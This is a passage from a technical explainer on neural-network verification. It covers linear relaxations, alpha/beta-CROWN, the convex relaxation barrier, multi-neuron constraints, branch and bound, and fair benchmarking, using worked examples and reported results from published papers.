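In the example, the range [−2, 2] is symmetric, so every slope gives the same area, 4, but the slope still strongly affects the lower limit on the output. The table compares three slopes, each used for both neurons, on a + b and a + b − x₁, which both have a true minimum of 0. A network can carry x₁ forward as ReLU(x₁ + 1) − 1.

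| Slope α | Lower limit on a + b | Lower limit on a + b − x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |

A slope of 0 is exact for the first output, and a slope of 0.5 is exact for the second. The best slope therefore depends on how later layers use the neuron's output, so no rule based only on the neuron's range can find it.

α-CROWN searches for it. It treats the slopes as variables, computes how the final bound responds to a small change in each, and adjusts them all to improve the bound. Since every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, the search can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. Each adjustment takes another bounding pass, so 20 adjustments cost roughly 20 times as much as plain CROWN, but the passes run well on a GPU. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with these optimised slopes.

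Optimising slopes does not help with the query y > 2.5, because the upper limit on y stays at 3. Both neurons have positive output weights, so this limit uses only the upper lines, which are already as low as straight lines can be.

### Sigmoid-like activations

With sigmoid, tanh and arctan, the verifier has to choose the upper line as well, because these functions are S-shaped and many different lines can touch the curve from above without crossing it.

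A small area is again a poor guide. Let σ be the sigmoid and let its input z lie in [0, 4], where the curve bends downwards, so every tangent stays above it. The tangent at the midpoint, z = 2, leaves a smaller area between itself and the curve than any other upper line. The table compares it with the tangent at z = 4.

| Upper line | Area above the curve | Upper limit on σ(z) | Upper limit on σ(z) − z/2 |
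|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at 2 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| Tangent at 4 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| True maximum | | 0.98 | 0.50 |

If the output is σ(z), its maximum is at z = 4, so only the height of the line at that end matters. The smallest-area line gives 1.09 there, although a sigmoid never reaches 1. If the output is σ(z) − z/2, the maximum is at the other end and the smallest-area line is the better one. In a full network, where each neuron's line needs to be low depends on which input is worst for the output, and that input depends on all the other neurons. Finding the best set of lines for the whole network is a non-convex optimisation problem that usually takes too long to solve.

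In *DualApp*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that verifiers also introduce error by fitting their lines to computed ranges that are wider than the true ones. In their small example with two hidden layers, the computed ranges are exact in the first layer, 15 and 21 per cent too wide in the second, and 72 per cent too wide at the outputs. A line that is tight over the computed range may be loose over the true range.

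The true range takes too much computation to find, so DualApp estimates it by running 1,000 random inputs from P through the network and recording the smallest and largest value that reaches each neuron. The true range contains this inner range and lies within the usual computed one. For the upper line, DualApp generally tries the tangent at the top of the inner range and checks that it stays above the curve on the whole computed range. If it does not, DualApp uses a line that starts on the curve at the bottom of the computed range and touches the curve again further up. It chooses lower lines symmetrically. Because the check covers the whole computed range, the lines remain sound even when unlucky samples make them looser.

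A second version replaces the random inputs with gradients. For each neuron, it starts from the original image and takes one step in the direction that raises the neuron's value and one in the direction that lowers it. In Wu and colleagues' measurements on 16 networks, this version always certified a larger radius than sampling did, but it took longer. This contradicts one part of their paper, where they call it faster and less precise.

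Wu and colleagues report that the sampling version of DualApp improves the average certified radius by up to 71.22 per cent over an older tool, RobustVerifier. The certified radius is the largest radius at which a tool can prove robustness, and here it is averaged over 100 images. The 71.22 per cent figure is for an eight-layer convolutional network with sigmoid activations, trained on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives all the results for that network.

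| Tool | Average certified radius | DualApp's gain |
|---|---|---|
| DualApp | 0.14119 | |
| RobustVerifier | 0.08246 | 71.22% |
| VeriNet | 0.12376 | 14.08% |
| DeepCert | 0.12448 | 13.42% |
| NeWise | 0.14551 | −2.97% |

NeWise did slightly better than DualApp on the network with the largest gain. Wu and colleagues think this is because NeWise is provably the tightest method for networks in which every neuron pushes the output in a consistent direction. Over all 17 sigmoid networks in the main comparison, DualApp beat the best of its four rivals by a median of 2.1 per cent, but it was slower. It took 37 seconds on the eight-layer network, compared with about 13 for the others, and nearly 15 seconds on the smallest MNIST convolutional network, compared with one.

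A larger certified radius increases the fraction of queries decided only if some queries have a radius between the old limit and the new one. When the certified radius grows by 2 per cent, few queries will usually fall in that range.

### The triangle's false alarm

For ReLU networks, a linear-programming solver can use both lower sides of the triangle at once, whereas bound propagation has to choose a single line. The solver's bound is only slightly tighter than the one bound propagation gives with well-chosen slopes. Salman and colleagues prove a duality theorem which implies that, if the ranges of the hidden neurons stay the same, the best slopes give exactly the solver's bound.

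On the query y > 2.5, the solver also gives 3, and it can return the input (1, 0) as a candidate violation. At this point, the input to both ReLUs is 1. The triangle relaxation allows each neuron an output of 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, for a total of 3. The network's actual output is 1 + 1 = 2, so the alarm is false. The relaxation overestimates the output by 1, while the actual output is only 0.5 below the threshold.

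To find the cause, we can restore the exact ReLUs one at a time, as before. With the exact ReLU for a, the output at (1, 0) falls to 2.5, which no longer violates the property. But the false alarm moves to (1, 1), where a is 2 and the triangle allows b to be 1 instead of 0. Restoring b instead moves the false alarm to (1, −1), so neither neuron's relaxation is the sole cause.

The error comes from treating the neurons separately. Each point on an upper line is a weighted average of a neuron's outputs at the two ends of its range. At z = 1, the value of 1.5 is three quarters of the output at z = 2 plus one quarter of the output at z = −2. Each neuron can reach 2 at some input, so this mixture is reasonable for either neuron alone. But for both to have it, they would have to reach 2 together at least half the time, and no input makes both reach 2.

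### The convex relaxation barrier

Three is the best limit here for any method that relaxes each ReLU separately as a function of its own input z. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a ReLU, so no such method can use a tighter shape. Salman and colleagues call this restriction the convex relaxation barrier. They prove that it also applies to verifiers that solve the dual problem, in which every trial solution gives a valid bound.

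To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, they computed the best possible triangle bounds on trained networks. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its range, and then used the resulting triangles to solve the final query. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

The table shows the share of MNIST test images certified as robust on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The fast method is a bound-propagation algorithm by Wong and Kolter. The exact method is mixed-integer programming, with a limit of one hour per problem. The last column is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the exact method found no violation.

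| Training | Radius | Fast method | Best triangle bounds | Exact method | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 86.6% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| With the fast method's bounds | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

On the adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.1, the best triangle bounds certified about 10 percentage points more of the images than the fast method. The exact method certified another 27 points, even though it often ran out of time. Most of the robust images that the fast method missed therefore could not be certified by any method of this kind, regardless of computing time.

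The barrier hardly mattered for the network in the last row, which was trained using the fast method's own bounds. For that network, the best triangle bounds came within 3 points of the exact answer. As with intervals, how loose a relaxation is depends a good deal on how the network was trained.

A second experiment measured certified radii on ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius certified by triangle methods was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which PGD found a violation. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller for all the networks. PGD can miss violations, so part of this gap may be due to the attack. The results in the table avoid this problem because an exact method settled the additional images.

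### Joint constraints on several neurons

To get below 3, the relaxation has to record that a and b cannot both be large. We can write ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2, and |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it is at most 2. It follows that

a + b ≤ x₁ + 1.

This single inequality lowers the upper bound on y to 2, the true maximum, and settles the query. Neither triangle implies it, because it contains both a and b.

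*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) presents kPoly, a tool that derives such constraints automatically. The paper uses the same two neurons as an example, but with the output a + 2b and the property that the output never exceeds 4. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 5. Adding the joint constraint lowers the bound to 4, which proves the property.

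1. Compute ranges for all the neurons with DeepPoly.
2. Put the unstable neurons into groups of k, so that those with the largest triangles are together.
3. For each group, find upper limits on every combination of the ReLU inputs with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. A pair needs 8 such limits and a group of three needs 26.
4. Divide the region that these limits describe into 2ᵏ pieces, one for each on/off pattern, and compute the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU outputs on all of them.
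5. Add the inequalities that describe this set to the linear program.

In the example, the third step bounds both the sum and the difference of the two ReLU inputs between −2 and 2. These bounds rule out the impossible corner where both inputs equal 2, and the fourth step turns them into the constraint above.

The fourth step is slow because the number of pieces doubles with every additional neuron, and computing the convex set takes exponential time in the worst case. Singh and colleagues therefore compute the set directly only for groups of two or three neurons. For larger groups, they combine the constraints from all the smaller groups inside them, which is looser but much faster.

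On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons and a radius of 0.015, the box around the possible outputs had a volume of about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with single neurons, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. The volume is the product of ten output widths, so moderate reductions in each width shrink it greatly. Compared with single neurons, pairs made each output's range about 5 times narrower on average and groups of three made it about 8 times narrower, so most of the benefit came from moving from single neurons to pairs.

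*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact convex sets with approximations that are faster to compute, and extends the approach to other activation functions. It verified up to 14 per cent more images than earlier tools on ReLU networks, up to 30 per cent on sigmoid networks and up to 34 per cent on tanh networks. It also verified a network for autonomous driving within a few minutes, which no precise method had managed before.

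### Relaxing one neuron over all its inputs

A verifier can also get past the convex relaxation barrier one neuron at a time, by relating each neuron's output to its individual inputs and not only to their weighted sum. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*.

In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ ReLU(1 + x₂) = 1 + x₂. Similarly, b ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 2. Each inequality describes only one neuron, but together they are as good as the joint constraint. The triangle loses this information because it depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂, and its upper line is the average of the two inequalities a ≤ 1 + x₁ and a ≤ 1 + x₂.

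A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, so the verifier adds only those the current solution violates. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that their fast propagation algorithm proves more than the strongest possible method limited by the barrier.

This approach also helps where grouping unstable neurons cannot. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) considers the larger of two inputs in [0, 1], written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The network has only one unstable neuron, so kPoly has nothing to pair it with and also gives 1.5. A constraint that also includes x₂ can bound the ReLU's output by 1 − x₂, which lowers the upper bound on the whole expression to 1.

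### Cutting planes

The constraint a + b ≤ x₁ + 1 is a cutting plane, a linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any real violation. Cutting planes come from integer programming, where solvers generate them in large numbers. They are hard to use quickly because plain bound propagation cannot handle constraints that link several neurons.

GCP-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, gives each cutting plane a multiplier t, which can be any number from zero up. Since x₁ + 1 − a − b is never negative, adding t times this quantity to the output cannot make it smaller, and so

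a + b ≤ (1 − t)(a + b) + t(x₁ + 1).

The right-hand side contains only neurons and inputs, so bound propagation can handle it as usual. The limit is 3 when t = 0, 2.5 when t = 0.5, and 2 when t = 1. GCP-CROWN improves the multipliers together with the slopes, in the same way as α-CROWN, without having to call a linear-programming solver for every bound.

BICCOS finds its cutting planes from cases that the verifier has already settled. Suppose the verifier has checked the case where a and b are both on. The output is then 2x₁, which is at most 2, so there is no violation. Give each neuron a variable, p or q, that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Any violation must then satisfy

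p + q ≤ 1.

The triangle relaxation allows p and q to take fractional values, with a ≤ 2p and b ≤ 2q. Adding these inequalities gives a + b ≤ 2(p + q) ≤ 2, so the query is UNSAT and the verifier does not have to check the other three cases.

This second kind of cutting plane excludes inputs that the real network accepts, such as (1, 0), where both neurons are on. It is sound only for the query that produced it, because the excluded inputs are known to be safe for that query. If c were 1.5, the case with both neurons on would contain a violation and the inequality would not hold.

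### What no convex relaxation can do

Joint constraints can in principle cover a whole layer, or several layers at once. One might expect that with enough of them the bounds would always become exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that they do not. One of their examples has two inputs in [−1, 1] and a first layer with

- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0, and the input (−1, 1) gives u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2. A convex set that contains two points also contains every point between them, so every convex relaxation of the first layer includes the midpoint, where u₁ and u₂ are both 1. The output there is 0, but no input produces that point, and the true minimum output is 1.

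Constraints on the later layers cannot remove the midpoint, because they only describe how those layers transform their inputs. Multiplying the output weights by a large enough number makes the error arbitrarily large.

A relaxation that covers all the layers of this network together would be exact. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that a relaxation covering fewer layers at a time becomes inexact if one inserts enough layers that pass their values on unchanged, because no constraint then spans both halves of the network. They also show that if a relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole, its error can be arbitrarily large on some networks. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

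Rewriting a network without changing the function it computes can sometimes make its bounds exact, and this works for more functions with joint constraints than with single-neuron relaxations. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation, which treats each neuron separately. With joint constraints on whole layers, any function a ReLU network can compute has a version with exact bounds. The proof does not give a practical method, because it adds layers that clip the output to its exact range and so requires already knowing the bounds being sought.

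The more practical approach is to split the query into cases and bound each one separately. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that, with the worst order of splitting, the best joint relaxation of each layer never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation. In one example, it needs exponentially fewer cases and exponentially less time than DeepPoly. On most networks, however, the joint bounds take so long to compute that having fewer cases may not save time.

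They suggest using joint constraints more in splitting, and write that all existing splitting methods bound their cases with single-neuron relaxations. This is too strong, since they themselves cite a 2022 paper by Ferrari and colleagues on case splitting guided by multi-neuron relaxations, and GCP-CROWN and BICCOS also use constraints on several neurons while splitting.

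## Splitting the query into cases

A convex relaxation has to cover both states of an unstable ReLU, on and off, with a single shape. Branch and bound handles the two states separately. If its bounds do not settle a query, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two smaller queries, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each query, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The verifier can also cut the input region in two, which narrows the ranges of many neurons at once.

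The verifier then bounds the output on each part. If the upper bound is at most c, the part contains no violation and the verifier discards it. Otherwise, it runs a candidate input through N. A real violation ends the search with SAT, and a false alarm leads to another split. If no parts remain, the answer is UNSAT. Li and colleagues describe this as a CEGAR loop that refines the relaxation instead of the network's structure.

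In the a + b example, both inputs lie in [−1, 1], a is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and Q is y > 2.5. The triangle relaxation gives an upper limit of 3. Splitting on a gives two halves:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then a is 0 and y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The verifier discards this half.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then a is x₁ + x₂ and y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which is still 3 at (1, 1).

As before, the alarm at (1, 1) is false because the relaxation makes b too high. Recomputing the range of x₁ − x₂ does not help, because it is still [−2, 2] in this half. The verifier therefore has to split on b as well.

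| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| a off, b relaxed | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| a on, b on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| a on, b off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

All three limits are below 2.5, so the query is UNSAT. The verifier did not need to split on b in the half where a is off, so it checked three cases instead of all four on/off patterns.

### Why it finishes, and how long it can take

Branch and bound is sound because the cases together cover the whole query and the bound in each case is sound. To show that it is also complete, Zhang and colleagues rely on the network having finitely many neurons. In the worst case, the verifier fixes every ReLU. The output is then a linear function of the inputs, so no approximation remains and any violation the verifier finds is real. This argument does not carry over to sigmoid networks, because a sigmoid is still curved within each piece after splitting.

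Splitting on k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Because verification is NP-complete, no method of choosing splits is likely to avoid this growth on every query.

Many queries need far fewer cases because the bounds settle large parts early. Li and colleagues found that an established method of choosing which neurons to split needed a median of 5 branches but a mean of 33,533 on a wide CIFAR-10 classifier. A small number of queries therefore accounted for nearly all the branches.

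### Carrying the split into the bounds

Fixing a neuron also adds a constraint on the inputs, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Plain bound propagation makes the neuron linear, but it cannot propagate the constraint, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett explain in *Closing the Loop* (2026). The output bounds therefore cover the whole box, including inputs outside the case.

This did no harm in the table above, because each limit is reached at an input that belongs to its case. But suppose the output were a + b + x₂. In the half where a is off, the relaxation would give

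y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

Over the box, the right-hand side reaches 2 at (1, 1), but that input belongs to the other half.

β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each split constraint a multiplier β that can be any number from zero up. In this half, −(x₁ + x₂) is never negative, so adding β times this quantity keeps the upper bound valid:

y ≤ (½ − β)(x₁ + x₂) + 1.

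With β = ½, the limit falls from 2 to 1, the true maximum in this half. β-CROWN optimises the multipliers together with the slopes of the lower lines. GCP-CROWN also assigns multipliers to cutting planes and optimises them in the same way.

A verifier also needs to use these constraints to be complete. If it ignored them, it could still raise false alarms at inputs outside the case after every neuron is fixed, and it would have no neurons left to split.

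### Clipping the input region

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) shrinks the input region and the neuron bounds inside each case. In the a + b example, the relaxation before any split gives y ≤ x₁ + 2. A violation requires y > 2.5, and therefore x₁ > 0.5, so the verifier can drop the rest of the box.

With x₁ in [0.5, 1], the range of both ReLU inputs shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−0.5, 2]. The upper line for an input z becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and adding the two lines gives

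y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

One round of clipping therefore settles the query without any split, at the cost of one more bounding pass.

Clipping works less well when the margin is very small. If c were exactly 2, each round would halve the remaining range of x₁, but the upper limit would always stay above 2. The three cases in the table would still prove the property.

### Splitting neurons or inputs

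Cutting an input can tighten every relaxation that depends on it, but how much this helps depends on the input chosen. In the a + b example, cutting x₂ at 0 leaves both halves with a limit of 2.67. Cutting x₁ at 0 gives limits of 1.33 and 2.67, and another cut at 0.5 settles the half with the 2.67 limit, so this split also takes three cases.

Splitting the input suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 parts. A network that classifies CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs, so doing the same would give 2³⁰⁷² parts. Li and colleagues call input splitting intractable for images and split neurons instead.

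Input cuts can also fail when an output comes very close to the limit. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, consider x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which outputs the larger of two inputs in [0, 1]. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Suppose the verifier halves the range of x₁ n times, always keeping the part next to 1. The upper limit on that part is

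1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

After ten cuts the upper bound is about 1.001, which is still too high because the output reaches 1, leaving no room for overestimation. If c were 1.01, seven cuts would be enough for this part.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, cuts along the line x₁ = x₂ instead, where the ReLU switches on. It rotates the coordinates to match the cut and puts a box around each half. These boxes include points outside the original square, so the limit is still 1.5 at first. But the ReLU is now either always on or always off in each half, and DCut uses this to compute the bounds again in the original coordinates. In the half where the ReLU is on, the output is x₂, which is at most 1. The other half works similarly, so one split proves the property.

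In deeper layers, a neuron's input is not a linear function of the network's inputs, and DCut has only linear bounds on it. DCut therefore splits the query into up to three parts: one where the lower bound guarantees the neuron is on, one where the upper bound guarantees it is off, and one where its state is uncertain. Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that the procedure ends.

On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer parts than ReluVal, a 2018 tool that cuts one input at a time, for 93.53 per cent of the queries. For one query, DCut verified the property with 64 parts, while ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 11.58 per cent of the queries, because it has to call a linear-programming solver to find the bounds of each new part. The paper leaves combining DCut with α,β-CROWN for future work.

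### Which neuron to split

The established method, BaBSR, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. FSB computes the bounds that candidate splits produce, which takes longer per decision. Li and colleagues' method, DRG-BaB, multiplies each neuron's relaxation gap at the false-alarm input by the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound.

In the a + b example, the rule for finding a candidate gives (1, −1). The upper line for a is 1 too high there, while the line for b is exact, so DRG-BaB splits on a. In the half that remains open, the candidate is (1, 1), where only the line for b is too high, so DRG-BaB splits that half on b. This gives the three cases in the table.

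Li and colleagues tested all three methods inside α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Method | Mean branches | Median branches | Mean time (s) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | BaBSR | 1,699 | 1 | 9.80 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | DRG-BaB | 8 | 0 | 7.07 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | FSB | 6 | 0 | 10.27 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | BaBSR | 33,533 | 5 | 25.18 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | DRG-BaB | 52,884 | 4 | 30.90 | 4% |
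| CIFAR-10 Wide | FSB | 19,768 | 3 | 19.61 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | BaBSR | 63,474 | 52 | 40.66 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | DRG-BaB | 48,757 | 50 | 29.37 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | FSB | 34,936 | 32 | 26.11 | 3% |
| MNIST ConvBig | BaBSR | 911 | 0 | 8.53 | 1% |
| MNIST ConvBig | DRG-BaB | 996 | 0 | 9.64 | 1% |
| MNIST ConvBig | FSB | 651 | 0 | 8.40 | 1% |

Li and colleagues include FSB only as a reference because each of its decisions takes a lot of computation. Yet FSB had the lowest mean time on three of the four networks and never timed out more often than the others. DRG-BaB had the lowest mean time only on the deep network, where most queries needed no splitting. As noted earlier, its median time was lower on the wide network, and this was also true on the base network. It decided nearly the same fraction of queries as BaBSR, with timeout rates always within one percentage point of BaBSR's.

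A separate test supports its focus on the upper lines, which α,β-CROWN cannot adjust. When Li and colleagues also counted the gaps above the lower lines, the mean number of branches on the base network rose from 578 to 43,855. These means cover only queries that both versions solved, which is why 578 is far below the figure in the table.

### Which case to bound first

The order of the cases matters mainly for SAT queries, because the verifier can stop once it finds a real violation. For UNSAT queries, it has to settle every case.

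The usual method is first come, first served. Zhang and colleagues' tool, Oliva, starts with the cases that seem most likely to contain a violation. It gives each open case the score

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/pₘᵢₙ.

Here depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the computed lower limit on the safety margin, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With more splits there is less approximation, so an alarm that remains is more likely to be real. A more negative p means the relaxed network violates the property by more.

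In Zhang and colleagues' example, the first split gives two halves with p = −2.0 and p = −1.8. A first-come, first-served search splits both halves and finds a real violation after bounding seven cases, counting the original query. Oliva splits the half with p = −2.0 first and finds a real violation after five cases.

One version of Oliva always picks the branch with the highest score. Another sometimes picks a lower-scoring branch at random in case the scores are misleading, and does so less often as the search goes on. Running this second version with a different random seed changes the order in which it explores the cases.

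Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 queries across five networks and report speedups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10. Typical gains were smaller, and Oliva helped most on SAT queries. A verifier that runs an attack first would probably gain less, because the attack would already find the easy violations.

### Making only the violated neurons exact

Gokavarapu's method, mentioned earlier, restores the exact ReLU for selected unstable neurons and passes the resulting query to an exact solver. If the solver finds no violation, the verifier can discard the case, because making more neurons exact can only remove solutions.

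If the solver returns a false alarm, at least one relaxed neuron has a value that its ReLU would not produce. The method adds one or more of these neurons to the exact set, which rules out that false alarm, and runs the solver again. With k unstable neurons, this takes at most k refinements.

In the a + b example, both neurons end up exact, so the method saves nothing. It can help in a larger network if most neurons stay relaxed, since the solver then has to consider only the on/off patterns of the exact ones.

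Gokavarapu also allows for a candidate that violates no ReLU but is still safe, and splits such cases further. With exact arithmetic this cannot happen, because the candidate would be a true run of the network that satisfies Q. So only a time limit or a solver failure should force a split at this stage. The paper proves that the method is sound but includes no experiments, so the method's effect on running time is unknown.

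### Properties that compare two runs

Global robustness requires that any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε give outputs that differ by at most δ, so a verifier must compare two runs of the same network. It can track the difference between the runs at each neuron, as in differential verification, but relaxing that difference is another source of false alarms.

If the inputs to a ReLU in the two runs differ by d, the outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d, so they are equal when d is 0. But if d can be anything from −1 to 1, the smallest convex shape that covers all the possibilities allows the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 even when d is 0.

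In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove this error by splitting on the sign of d. Their tool, SABRE, chooses the split that it estimates will improve the output bound most. SABRE is incomplete because the sign of d shows which run has the larger input, but not whether the ReLU is on in either run.

The SABRE experiments used 817 global robustness queries. RaVeN, a bounding tool that does not split, ran on each query first. The table shows how many more queries each kind of split then solved. For neuron splits, it gives the better result of two versions. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs.

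| Network | Queries | Solved by RaVeN | Added by neuron splits | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE raised the total from 115 to 319, but 61 per cent of the queries remained unsolved.

On CIFAR-10, neuron splits solved more queries than SABRE at ε = 1/256 (16 versus 5), but fewer at ε = 3/256 (4 versus 8). When the two inputs are very close, their differences are small at every layer, so relaxing those differences adds little error. The CIFAR-10 network also has many more unstable neurons than the others, which leaves more error for neuron splits to remove. Fukuda and colleagues note that a tool could consider both kinds of split, but SABRE splits only on differences.

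### Networks in a feedback loop

When a network controls a vehicle or a robot, each output changes the state that the network reads next. A verifier has to follow this loop for many steps, and the network's relaxation isn't the only source of error at each step. The equations of motion are often nonlinear, so they need a relaxation too. If the verifier also puts a box around the possible states after each step, it discards information about how the state variables depend on one another.

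CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, extends branch and bound to the whole loop. It can split a neuron in the controller or the range of a state variable at any time step. Splitting a variable's range partway through the run tightens the relaxation of every equation that uses that variable. CLIPPER scores both kinds of split by how much a small change at that point affects the final bound.

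State splitting was tested on two benchmarks, with each problem divided into 96 parts. Splitting at later steps too, rather than only at the start, reduced the volume of the computed set of final states by factors of 1.4 and 1.7, but took 25 and 15 per cent longer, respectively.

CLIPPER also relaxes each equation of motion as a whole instead of term by term. On a benchmark with a steerable vehicle, this made the set of states 3.3 times larger but cut the running time from 88 seconds to 12. The time saved can be used for more splits.

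Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 benchmark problems and CORA, the next best tool, solved 8. Four of the 12 problems have properties that do not hold, and a tool counted as solving those if it computed the set of reachable states. Of the 8 properties that do hold, CLIPPER proved 6 and CORA proved 5.

CORA was faster on three of those problems, taking 7.4 seconds on one where CLIPPER took 105.5. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CORA's zonotopes can rotate with a set of states, while CLIPPER's boxes cannot and so need more splits. All these proofs use a discrete-time version of each system, so they do not cover what a real vehicle does between time steps.

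## Measuring the gain and checking the verdicts

A tightening can remove false alarms or cases and still leave the user no better off. DCut, for instance, usually needed fewer parts than ReluVal on ACAS Xu but was rarely faster. Four measures help to tell whether a tightening was worth its cost:

- The decided fraction is the share of queries that a tool answers correctly, SAT or UNSAT, within the time limit.
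- The number of false alarms per query counts the candidate violations that turn out to be safe in the original network.
- The number of refinement rounds counts how often the tool refines the abstract query and calls the verifier again.
- The mean time with timeouts counted covers every query, with each undecided one entered at the time limit.

The first and last measure what the user gets. The other two help explain that result, but they can diverge. NARv undoes several steps before it calls the verifier again, and CLEVEREST's attacks raise false alarms without calling the verifier.

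The figures below are invented. They show the times in seconds for a baseline tool and two modified versions, B and C, on five queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

| Query | Baseline | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | timeout |
| 4 | timeout | 600 | timeout |
| 5 | timeout | 800 | timeout |
| Decided fraction | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Mean time on decided queries | 20 | 304 | 7.5 |
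| Mean time with timeouts counted | 412 | 304 | 603 |

B decides two more queries than the baseline but looks slower if timeouts are left out. On the three queries that both decide, B takes 40 seconds on average and the baseline takes 20. B's mean over all the queries it decides is even higher, because it includes slow answers to queries that the baseline doesn't decide. When timeouts are included, B has a lower mean time than the baseline.

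C fails to decide the third query, and it is the slowest of the three methods when timeouts are counted. On the two queries that both C and the baseline decide, C averages 7.5 seconds against the baseline's 15.

The comparison also depends on the time limit. With a limit of 500 seconds, B would decide the same three queries as the baseline, with a slightly higher mean time (224 seconds against 212). A plot of the number of decided queries against time shows the result for every limit at once. The VNN-COMP organisers publish such plots, called cactus plots, for each benchmark.

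### Controls for a fair comparison

A test of a tightening should change the tightening and nothing else.

- **Same solver, hardware and time limit.** On one MNIST network, replacing Marabou with Planet helped more than merging neurons did.
- **A plain bound check first.** If the upper limit on the original network's output is at most c, the query needs no abstraction. CEGARETTE's evaluation lacks this control.
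- **An attack first.** Otherwise a method can gain on SAT queries merely because it happens to try an easy violation early.
- **Results by difficulty.** SAT and UNSAT queries need separate counts, and so do queries that the baseline finds easy and hard.
- **Checked answers.** A wrong UNSAT answer is often fast, so it improves both the running time and the apparent decided fraction.

Start-up time can also distort a comparison. Among the tools in VNN-COMP 2026, it ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. PyRAT, which came third, took less than three seconds to prove each of the first 45 ACAS Xu queries, excluding its start-up time, which the organisers subtracted.

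Konstantin Kaulen sorted queries by difficulty to build one of the 2026 benchmarks. He ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness queries, covering six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. For each network, he chose two queries that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. A tool with different strengths from α,β-CROWN might rank the queries differently.

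### The 2026 competition

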